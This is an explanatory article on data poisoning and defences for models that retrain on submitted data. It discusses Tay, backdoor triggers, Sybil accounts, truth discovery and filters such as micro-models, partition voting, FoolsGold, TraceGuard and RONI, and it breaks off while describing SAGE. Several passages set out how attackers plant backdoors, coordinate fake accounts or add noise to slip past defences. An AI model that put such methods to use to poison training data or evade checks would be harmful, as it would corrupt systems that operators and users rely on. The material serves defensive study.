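# Defending models against poisoned and fraudulent data by cross-checking inputs and retraining on verified cases

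## How a model that learns from submitted data can be attacked

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds examples that cause the trained model to make mistakes, either in general or in the cases the attacker cares about. Many models in daily use are vulnerable because they keep learning from material that outsiders send in. Spam filters learn from email, fraud detectors from card payments, and language models from web pages. Each such item is a submission, and a submission made to change what the model learns is a poisoned input.

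One defence is to test each submission before adding it to the training data. This test is the admission check. An admission check that compares a submission with other submissions, or with an outside source, is a cross-check. The operator adds the submissions that pass to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the cycle as new submissions arrive. This retraining loop is meant to keep the model current while keeping attackers' material out.

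### Why operators keep retraining

An operator could shut out poisoners by training the model once and never again, but a malware detector left unchanged can miss much more malware as the years pass. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four standard detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014 only. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. The strongest detector, a decision-tree method named LightGBM, scored 97.5% on unseen apps from those two years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 onwards. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 50.5% and then 64.1%, while false alarms stayed below 3% throughout.

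The yearly figures behind these averages vary widely, with a partial recovery from 2019 to 2022. On an older dataset, the same method fell only from 86% to about 67% and then levelled off. The size of the decay therefore depends heavily on the data.

Detectors become less accurate partly because malware authors adapt to them. They often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the verdicts and change the code until nothing flags it (*Trident*, 2026). In response, experts usually label new samples at intervals, and the operator retrains the detector on them. This helps, though perhaps not for long. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that models trained on 2023 data to detect the domain names that malware generates to reach its operators had low error rates at first but degraded rapidly within a year or two.

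The operator has to keep collecting new data from sources that attackers can also reach. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders out, whereas builders of training sets accept data from them. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a data-collecting program to find, or send it directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles.

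### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of a system that learned from its users without an adequate check. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to chat like a teenage girl and learn language from its conversations. Within hours, a user of the message board 4chan urged others to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets within 16 hours, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended the account, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

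Some of this output was not the result of poisoning, because users found that Tay would repeat a phrase on command, and repeating a phrase does not change the model. But Tay also produced such language without being told to. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it brought up Hitler. IEEE Spectrum describes the repeating as a built-in function, while Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* treats its origin as publicly unknown. Because the repeated and learned output are mixed together, Tay is poor evidence of how fast poisoning works, but better evidence of how little an attacker needs to attempt it. The users who attacked Tay needed only accounts and a shared plan, without any access to Microsoft's systems.

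### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion is the other main way to make a model err. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input so that the model misjudges it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) places poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment. It reports that researchers found 100 pages altered to fool a commercial phishing detector among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

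Evasion and poisoning are clearly distinct for a model that never retrains, but in a retraining loop one input can do both. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card for a payment that resembles the owner's usual shopping, and the bank's model approves it. This is evasion, and the payment is a fraudulent input, meaning a false submission made to gain from the model's decision on it. If the owner hasn't disputed the payment by the time the bank next retrains, the bank's records list it as genuine. The next model then learns to accept similar payments, so the thief has poisoned it, quite possibly without meaning to.

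An attacker may also plan to both fool the current model and corrupt what it learns later. FIU News' *How poisoned data can trick AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who shines a red laser at the cameras of a train station, where the system mistakes the light for a train's brake light and records the bay as occupied. If the system also learns from what it records, a month of flashes teaches it to treat the laser as a valid signal. NIST describes published attacks with the same structure on detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to accept them, and a later real attack then goes unnoticed.

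### What the attacker wants

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, divide poisoning attacks by their aim. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the model's overall error rate until legitimate users can no longer rely on it. An early example targeted SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores mail by the words in it. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, the attacker sends spam that contains many words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to penalise legitimate mail. The poisoned messages are correctly labelled as spam, so an admission check that only verified labels would let them all through.

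Attacks of this sort cause a large fall in the standard performance measures, so an operator who watches those measures will usually notice, though perhaps only after the damaged model is in use.

Targeted attacks make a model fail on chosen cases while leaving the rest alone. A fraudster, for example, would want a bank's model to fail on a single account or type of purchase. NIST calls such attacks notoriously hard to defend against. Attacking a whole subgroup takes more poisoned examples the larger the subgroup is, so a small one can be attacked with few. Overall accuracy barely changes because the targeted cases make up so little of the test data.

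A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Ordinary testing is likely to miss this because the test images don't have the patch. The attacker has to influence the training data and also place the trigger in a later input, and NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires both. This is an obstacle in many systems, but much less of one in a retraining loop, because the customer whose payments are used as training data will also make payments next month.

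### The loop, step by step

*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks for each phase of machine learning, from data collection through training and prediction to retraining. A loop that runs on outside submissions has five steps, and an attacker can act on all of them.

1. Submission. An outside party sends an item. The attacker chooses its content, when to send it and how many more to send, and can spread them over many accounts. Against recommendation systems, researchers have used fake users to inject ratings that promote a chosen product.

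2. Admission check. The operator tests the item and keeps or discards it. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence, designs submissions to pass. Even without inside knowledge an attacker may learn from which items get through, much as malware authors learn from the scanners.

3. Labelling. Someone or something decides what the item is an example of. (In some systems this comes before the check, or is part of it.) Experts may do it, or customers who report fraud, or other software. Haque and colleagues labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and threw out those in between. Attackers often cannot write the label themselves, but they can submit files that they expect the labeller to classify in a useful way. In 2020 McAfee researchers noticed a burst of altered samples of one ransomware family on a virus-sharing platform, according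 to a record in PromptRiskDB, a public collection of AI security incidents. Some of the files would not even run, yet they still received the family's label. The record does not show that any model got worse as a result.

4. Retraining. The operator trains a new model on the training window, the stretch of past data that each retraining uses. A poisoned input works for as long as it stays in the window. Timing matters too. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared retraining on every batch of data with retraining only when a statistical test signalled that the data had changed. The accuracy was similar and the second policy needed fewer new models. (The task was telling malware families apart, and the team tuned the models on the test data, so the scores are upper limits.) Such a test reacts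 to the incoming samples. An attacker who supplies enough odd ones could presumably set off a retraining at a convenient moment, a possibility outside the scope of these experiments.

5. Deployment. The new model goes to work. The attacker can now probe it, evade it or present a trigger. Where the model's own decisions help to determine the next labels, as with the undisputed card payment, an error at this step becomes training data at the next turn.

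"Recursive training" in the loop above means repeatedly retraining the model on accepted data. This is not a standard name for the defence, and elsewhere the phrase often means training a model on its own outputs, a separate practice with its own problems.

### What an imperfect check lets through

Every admission check makes two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a bad submission in, and a false rejection keeps a good one out. If 100 submissions in a round of 10,000 are poisoned, a check that catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the others will accept 10 poisoned submissions and reject 198 good ones.

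| | Poisoned | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Accepted | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

The check has cut the poisoned share of the data from 1% to about 0.1%, but it has also rejected 198 good submissions, more than two thirds of everything it turned away. Good submissions make up most of the rejections because they outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, even though the check wrongly rejects only 2% of them. Staff who review the rejections will therefore spend most of their time on honest customers. If nobody reviews them, the model loses those good examples, and the loss is unlikely to be random. A check that rejects whatever looks unusual will tend to reject new but legitimate behaviour, which the operator retrains the model to learn.

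The 90% catch rate also depends on what attackers send, so it may not hold. If an adaptive attacker finds a style of submission that the check catches only half the time, 50 poisoned items get in instead of 10. An attacker who can't get a larger fraction past the check can still send more submissions. If 1,000 poisoned submissions arrive with the same 9,900 good ones, a check that still catches 90% admits 100 poisoned items in a single round, and the poisoned share is back at about 1%.

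At the original rates, if the operator removes nothing, ten rounds leave 100 poisoned items among 97,120 accepted submissions, which is still about 0.1%. Whether that is safe depends on the attack. Indiscriminate attacks, such as flipping labels, may need to poison a large percentage of the data. A targeted attack on a small subgroup needs far less, and for some language models a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough regardless of the training set's size. Keeping only the latest five rounds limits the build-up to 50 poisoned items at a time, but it also discards half of the good data, and an attacker can still work slowly across many rounds.

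## Comparing a submission with other submissions

An operator often has no trusted answer to check a submission against. Nobody has labelled the millions of packets that pass through a company's network, and a bank can't investigate every payment before it retrains its model. But the operator can check whether other submissions agree with the new one. If five people label the same photograph and four call it a stop sign, the operator can record a stop sign without looking at the picture. How strongly their agreement supports the label depends on why they agree.

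### Independent and copied answers

Suppose five checkers judge whether an item is genuine. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority is wrong only if at least three checkers err on the same item. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Four errors add 0.045% and five add 0.001%, for a total of about 0.9%.

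If all five copy their answer from one source, the majority is wrong whenever the source is, which is 10% of the time. Partial copying falls in between. With two copiers and three independent checkers the figure is 2.8%. With three copiers it is already back at 10%, because those three form a majority whatever the other two think. An operator who sees five identical answers on one item can't tell which of these situations produced them. (Outside records that copy each other raise the same problem.)

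An attacker does more damage than a copier. If one party controls two of the five checkers and always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the three honest checkers errs, which happens 27% of the time. An attacker who controls three checkers wins every vote. A defence based on agreement therefore needs votes that a single attacker can't easily influence. The designs below take such votes from other time periods, other sites, other contributors, or other properties of the same item.

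### Votes from different periods

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) uses detectors trained on traffic from different periods to find attacks in the training data of intrusion detectors. These detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues reasoned that most attacks appear in a few short bursts, so a detector trained on traffic from a different period would still flag them.

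1. Cut the training traffic into slices of three hours and train a small detector, or micro-model, on each. From 300 hours of traffic they got 100 micro-models.
2. Let every micro-model judge every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic. The label L is 0 if the micro-model finds the packet normal and 1 if it finds the packet abnormal.
3. Combine the labels into a score for the packet:

   score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

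The weight w of a micro-model is the number of packets it was trained on. The simpler version, which gives all micro-models equal weight, did almost as well. The final detector is trained only on packets whose score is at or below a threshold V. The remaining packets go into a second model, which describes abnormal traffic.

With equal weights, the score is the share of micro-models that flag the packet as abnormal. At a threshold of 0.35, the operator removes any packet that more than 35% of them flag. If all the unaffected micro-models flag an attack, it would have to be present in at least 65% of the slices to get through.

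Cretu and colleagues tried this with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, on real traffic from three servers.

| Detector and server | Attack packets detected, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 76.8% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
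| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% → 86.5% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

The gains are large, but the test contained only 250 attack packets, from four attacks on the same forum software, and the team chose the threshold that gave the best detection. False alarms also rose in five of the six cases. Even a rate of 0.10% means about 775 false alarms on the busiest server, which received 99 attack packets in the same period. The team suggested sending every flagged packet to an instrumented copy of the server, which could check whether the packet did any harm.

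The method depends on the attack being absent from most slices. Cretu and colleagues tested the opposite case by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. False alarms did not rise, so an operator watching only those would have missed the drop. Disguising the attack was less effective than repeating it. When the team used a tool to make 2,100 different-looking samples of attack code and spread them through the data, the micro-models still flagged every sample they had to judge. Each micro-model had learned the samples in its own slice, but these had too little in common with the samples in other slices. The check therefore misses an attacker who keeps sending the same thing for the whole training window.

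### Votes from other sites

An attack that fills one site's training data may be rare elsewhere. Cretu and colleagues therefore let sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic. The sites didn't exchange models of normal traffic, because normal traffic differs from site to site. The idea came partly from an earlier project, JAM, in which banks shared models of fraudulent transactions.

A site can use the models it receives in two ways. It can delete from its own detector every feature that also appears in a neighbour's abnormal model, which took 14 to 26 seconds. Or it can discard the training packets that match any neighbour's abnormal model and retrain, which took 11 to 33 minutes. The team poisoned one of the three servers at a time and left the other two clean. Detection on the poisoned server dropped to about half, and both methods restored it to 100%. Unlike retraining, deleting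 features raised false alarms to about double or more, because it also removed features of the site's legitimate traffic.

A hostile member can exploit this exchange by describing another site's ordinary traffic as abnormal. The other site will then remove that traffic from its own training data. Cretu and colleagues recognised this problem and left the defence to later work.

### Participants who test each other's updates

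In collaborative (or federated) learning, many participants train one model without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates. The server can't inspect the data behind an update, so a poisoned one is hard to recognise. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, had the other participants check updates, since they have data to test them on.

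The server first averages the updates in small groups to make a handful of trial models. It sends each trial model to several participants whose updates are not in it. They run it on their own data and report, yes or no, whether it classifies each class of item correctly. Zhao and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers over accuracy scores because a hostile tester could report an enormous score for a poisoned model. Where participants hold different kinds of data, they first tell the server which classes they have enough examples of, and it assigns the tests accordingly.

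The server then lowers the weight of any trial model that received bad reports. If e participants tested it and r of them reported a problem (at least one), its weight is

c = v × (1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²), or 0 if this is negative.

Zhao and colleagues set the constant v, a group's weight after a single bad report, to 0.5. One report halves the group's influence, and reports from at least half the testers remove it. In an experiment with ten trial models, one of them poisoned, a weight of 0.75 failed to stop the attack. At 0.5, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, or about 10% with two reports. Running 30 tests of a small image classifier added a modest 110 megabytes of traffic per round.

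The testers can only report what shows up in their own data. Zhao and colleagues rely on an attacker usually having to enlarge a poisoned update for it to survive averaging, and on the enlarged update lowering a small group's accuracy on the normal task. But when the enlargement matched the size of the group, the trial model did well on both the normal task and the attacker's. The check also needs a shared model that is already good (about 90% accurate in these experiments), because otherwise a poor score is weak evidence of poisoning. They also left out backdoors that depend on an added pixel pattern, which honest testers would not have in their data.

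Hostile testers are the other weak point. If 10 of 100 participants are hostile and three participants test each trial model, Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a group with a poisoned update gets three hostile testers, who could hide it, at 0.0003. But hostile testers can also lie about good updates. With 10% hostile participants, about 27% of honest groups would get at least one hostile tester, who could halve the group's weight. If half the participants were hostile, at least two of the three testers would be hostile in about half of all cases, and two reports against a group are enough to discard it.

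### One model per contributor

Cretu trained each micro-model on a slice of time, whereas Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, trained one model per contributor. Each model learns labels only from its own contributor, though it may also use everyone else's images without their labels. When a new image arrives, all the models classify it and the system combines their answers. The operator needs only a reliable tag on every item that identifies its contributor. The operator removes no data and doesn't need to find out which contributors are hostile.

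In the experiments, five contributors supplied the training data, and one to three of them were attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, put its own trigger on all its images and gave them all the label it wanted the trigger to produce. The experiments used three standard image collections of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). With one attacker, an ordinary model trained on the pooled data correctly classified 0.5% to 12% of the images with a trigger, depending on the collection, while the contributor-aware system correctly classified 93% to 98%. With three attackers, the contributor-aware system correctly classified 92% to 97%.

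The vote still produced the right answer with three of the five models compromised, probably because the attackers weren't working together. Each used a different trigger and target class, so the three compromised models had no wrong answer in common, while the two uncompromised models both gave the right one. Three contributors who shared a trigger and a target would have had a majority. The experiments therefore show resistance to several separate attackers, but not to one attacker who opens three accounts.

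### Limiting each item to one vote

The designs so far rely on assumptions about how widely an attack has spread. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that requires only a limit on the number of poisoned items.

A hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from an item's content, assigns each item to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on the item's content, so adding or removing other items never moves it to another group. The operator trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every new input. A poisoned item can therefore corrupt only the model trained on its group and change at most one vote on each input.

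Suppose 100 models classify a submission, and 70 vote "genuine" while 30 vote "fraudulent". Each poisoned item can move one vote from "genuine" to "fraudulent", which narrows the lead by two. After 19 insertions the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so the answer is still "genuine". A twentieth can produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order, so the tie changes the answer only if "fraudulent" comes before "genuine". For the general case, let n₁ be the votes for the winning class and n₂ the votes for its strongest rival, plus one if the rival comes first in the order. Their theorem shows that the answer can't change after up to (n₁ − n₂) / 2 insertions or deletions, rounded down.

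The operator gets such a figure for each prediction, and it holds against any attack, including one by someone who knows the defence. Predictions are less accurate, however, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data.

| Training data | Groups | Accuracy | Poisoned items that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
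| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Models that learn from only 20 examples each can still vote well together on easy images of digits, but not on photographs. The limit of nine items is 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the imperfect admission check in the earlier worked example let ten through in a single round. Going over the limit ends the guarantee, though an attack may still fail. The guarantee is stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images, because each model can then learn from all the images without labels, as in the contributor-aware system. In that case, predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstand 392 changed labels, at 89% accuracy.

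There may be little room to improve partition voting itself. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Progress would then have to come mostly from models that need less data.

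### Estimating who is reliable

All these votes treat the voters as roughly equal. An operator who has many answers from each contributor can do better by working out who tends to be right. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It describes each contributor with a table called a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. One contributor might recognise 95% of fraudulent payments but call 20% of genuine ones fraudulent.

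Neither the true labels nor these tables are known at the start, so the method estimates each from the other. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the two alternating steps. The first step chooses for each item the label that makes the contributors' answers most probable under the current tables. The second recalculates the tables from how often each contributor matched those labels. The operator can begin with a majority vote and repeat the steps until the results settle.

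This gives good contributors more weight. Suppose that one contributor, who is right 90% of the time, calls a payment fraudulent, while five others, each right 60% of the time, call it genuine. Suppose also that both answers are equally likely before the votes. The first vote favours "fraudulent" by 9 to 1, and the other five together favour "genuine" by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so "fraudulent" is slightly more likely. Weighting votes this way can work where a majority vote fails. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most workers are spammers. Majority voting keeps failing in that case however much data is collected, while the error of the Dawid-Skene method shrinks exponentially.

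The calculation multiplies the votes together, which is valid only if the contributors' errors are independent given the true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this as an assumption of the model. The assumption nearly holds for careless workers, because they make different mistakes, but it fails for contributors who coordinate.

### Many accounts, one attacker

Sybil identities are accounts that look separate but belong to one party. Suppose five honest contributors and ten Sybils label the same payments, and the Sybils all give the same false answers. The Sybils win the first majority vote. They then match the estimated labels perfectly, while the honest contributors often appear wrong, so the method gives the Sybils even more weight in the next step. Treating the Sybils as the unreliable ones would be just as consistent with the data. But the method only finds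 a locally best solution, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes, and here it starts from the Sybils' false labels.

An attacker may not need a majority on every item. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studied truth discovery methods, which estimate facts and the reliability of their sources together. Its attack uses optimisation to pick the false answers that cause the largest error on chosen items. The attack increased errors substantially, even though these methods are designed to give unreliable sources less weight.

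*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of the effect of coordination among false sources. It ran four truth-discovery methods on conflicting records of who wrote which book, with ten false sources added. The false sources each gave their own wrong answer in one version and all gave the same one in the other. The table shows the share of correct answers.

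| Method | Ten different false answers | Ten identical false answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthFinder | 53% | 1% |
| CRH | 58% | 23% |
| CATD | 55% | 10% |
| ACCU | 53% | 6% |

When the false sources gave different answers, the results were the same with ten of them as with one, so their number hardly mattered unless they agreed. The paper's own database system, KNDB, scored 63% in both versions. This comparison comes from KNDB's developers and covers one set of books, and a score of 63% would still leave many errors in a training set.

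To find coordinated accounts (Sybils), the operator can look for accounts that are too similar. FoolsGold, a defence for collaborative learning, reduces the weight of participants whose updates resemble each other over time. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested it with up to 15 Sybils among 25 participants, measuring the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Against identical Sybils, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888, practically the same as without an attack. With a defence that compared the size of each update with the median, the AUC dropped to 0.435, because with 15 Sybils the median update came from a Sybil.

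FoolsGold failed when the attackers then added random noise so that their updates no longer looked alike. Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, did well against these noisy Sybils as long as they were a minority, because the noise had moved their updates away from everyone else's. But FoolsGold had withstood identical Sybils whatever their share, and Krum could not. An attacker who knows which of the two defences an operator uses can choose the attack it handles worse. Using both kinds of check at once should be harder to beat. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that noise strong enough to hide the similarity will also lower the accuracy that honest testers measure.

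Another drawback of using similarity as evidence is that honest contributors also resemble each other when they are right. Shared mistakes are better evidence. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that groups similar workers, then asks them questions with known answers to find groups that give the same wrong answers. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network of language models that rank each other's responses, counts how often each pair of members supports one another. Members who do so far more often than chance would predict lose reputation, and those whose reputation falls below a set level must retake a test with known answers. Community Notes on the social network X instead looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

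Other defences examine the accounts instead of their votes. Fake accounts on a social network need real users to accept their friend requests, and some users are more resistant to these than others. In *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) found that existing Sybil detectors improved notably when the resistance of some users was known. The defence in the 2026 study of health records goes further and checks a participant's identity before admitting it. This makes extra votes harder to obtain, which voting depends on, but it can't stop a participant with a genuine identity who turns hostile.

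### Comparing several features of one item

An operator who can't assume that contributors are independent can still compare different properties of their submissions. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for collections of captioned images, which are used to train models that handle both images and text. A poisoned image-caption pair may look plausible by itself. But to change what the model learns, a small number of poisoned pairs must all push it in the same direction, and Li and colleagues expected this to leave traces across the collection.

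Before any training, TraceGuard uses an existing image and text model to measure six features of each image-caption pair. The first is whether the ten images most like this one have similar captions, and the second is whether the most similar captions belong to similar images. The third compares the results of following image neighbours and then text neighbours with the results of following them in the reverse order. The fourth is how much similarity drops between one medium and the other. The fifth is how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the collection, and the sixth is whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit the neighbouring images better.

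The program turns these measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It looks for a point where pairs with high counts separate from the rest, then adjusts the suspicious set, for instance by adding all pairs that share an unusual phrase. It removes this set without any information about how much of the data is poisoned, or whether any of it is.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the next best filter. When models were trained on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The ToxicTextCLIP attack was an exception. TraceGuard found 91% of its planted pairs, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing all the planted pairs lowered the rate to 1.55%, so the few that TraceGuard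 missed were enough for the attack to work.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. In two of three attacks, varying the wording of the captions didn't help, and TraceGuard still found every poisoned pair. Altering the images as well could hide almost all the poison of one attack, BadCLIP++, but its success rate without any defence then fell from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that an attack has to leave traces to work. The third attack contradicts it. With just two alternative wordings, TraceGuard's catch rate fell from 100% to 13%, while the undefended attack was, if anything, stronger than before. After filtering it succeeded 16% of the time, up from 1.6% for the original version. (The results varied widely between training runs.)

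Detection also depended on conditions that an operator can't easily see. TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ pairs with one image and text model but only 1% with a closely related one. When the team varied the share of poisoned data, TraceGuard missed every BadCLIP++ pair at all four levels tested below 5%. Yet it found them all in the main experiment, where, judging by the removal figures, only about 0.3% of the data was poisoned. The rest of the collection apparently affects detection a great deal.

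The six features are also not independent, since they come from the same pair of encoders, and the rankings share features. Li and colleagues caution that the count is not a probability of poisoning. Unusual but honest material can score highly on several features at once. On collections without any poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data, and 20% when the team mixed four sources. The losses were uneven, at 41% for one source and under 6% for another. In a retraining loop, an operator could lose that much good data in every round, even without an attacker.

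## Testing a submission against a small verified set

Comparing submissions with each other fails once a single party controls enough of them. A verified set is a small group of examples that someone has confirmed to be correct independently of the submissions, such as payments that a bank's investigators have checked with the cardholders. It avoids this problem because an attacker can't change it by sending more submissions.

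The operator can measure a submission's harm by training the model with and without it and comparing the two versions' accuracy on the verified examples. The operator can also measure how closely the submission resembles examples known to be good or bad.

### Measuring harm

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, measured the effect of the SpamBayes attack described earlier. When spam full of ordinary words made up 1% of the training mail, the filter no longer recognised 36% of legitimate messages as legitimate. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message Q before the filter learns from it:

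1. Draw 20 messages at random as a training set T, and another 50 as a test set V.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Count how many messages in V each filter classifies correctly, and subtract the count without Q from the count with Q.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the five differences.
5. Reject Q if the average loss of accuracy exceeds a threshold.

In the original design, V came from the same pool of mail as the training messages, so nobody had verified it. An operator with a verified set would use it as V instead.

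Nelson and colleagues tried the method on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average. About half of the 50 test messages were legitimate, so this was a loss of more than a quarter. Ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4, so a threshold between the two figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

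These attack messages were easy to detect, however. They were so long that about 200 of them held more than six times as many words as the other 10,000 messages combined. The tiny training set also magnifies each message's effect, since one message among 20 changes a filter far more than one among 10,000. It makes the measurement noisy too, which is probably why some ordinary spam appeared to do so much damage.

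The method also needs many training runs. Even if the operator reuses the same five filters trained without Q, a round of 10,000 submissions requires 50,005 runs. That is manageable for a word-counting filter that learns from 20 messages, but not for a large neural network. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, timed several defences on a set of house prices. Reject On Negative Impact took 15.69 seconds, while their own method, TRIM, took 0.02 seconds.

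In the same experiments, Reject On Negative Impact left a linear model with an error 18% larger than with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues explain that the method only detects points that have a large effect individually, whereas their attack used many points that resembled genuine data. Suppose the threshold for rejecting a point is a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point. A hundred poisoned points that each lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points would all pass, though together they might lower it by several percentage points.

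An attack on one future case may cause no measurable harm. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. When they tested this attack with 300 spam messages and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter classified 60% of the target emails differently. Reject On Negative Impact couldn't distinguish these messages from ordinary spam, because the damage fell on an email that had not yet arrived.

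Even an independently verified set can miss an attack on a rare kind of payment. If the attacker targets a kind that makes up one in 1,000 payments, a random verified set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. With 1,000 verified payments, the chance is still 37%. The operator can add rare cases to the set, but has to guess which ones an attacker will choose.

### Measuring resemblance

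A distance-based filter can test a submission without retraining the model. The operator represents each submission as a list of numbers and measures its distance from known examples with the same label. The filter rejects submissions whose distance exceeds a cut-off. If the operator sets the cut-off so that 95% of genuine examples pass, the filter will wrongly reject about 5% of good submissions, as long as good submissions continue to resemble those examples.

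In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) used outlier detection against poisoning attacks called optimal because they do as much damage as possible to a given model. The designers of these attacks hadn't accounted for filters, and the poisoned points were so unlike genuine data that filtering removed much of the attacks' effect. The defence didn't need an estimate of how much of the data was poisoned.

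Mislabeling genuine examples does less damage to an undefended model, but Paudice and colleagues found these examples much harder to detect. With the filter in place, this cruder attack did more harm. An attack's strength against an undefended model is therefore a poor predictor of its strength against a defended one.

#### SAGE

A filter given only clean examples has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) also use examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned, which show what a particular attack looks like. Their standard verified set for the CIFAR-10 image collection has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. By contrast, in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained detectors of poisoned images on 10% to 50% of their data.

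With only 22 examples, almost any classifier would memorise them. Han and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. They then froze the network and used it to measure the similarity s between each training image x and each verified image j. The suspicion score is a weighted average:

score(x) = Σ exp(τ × s(x, j)) × g(j) / Σ exp(τ × s(x, j))

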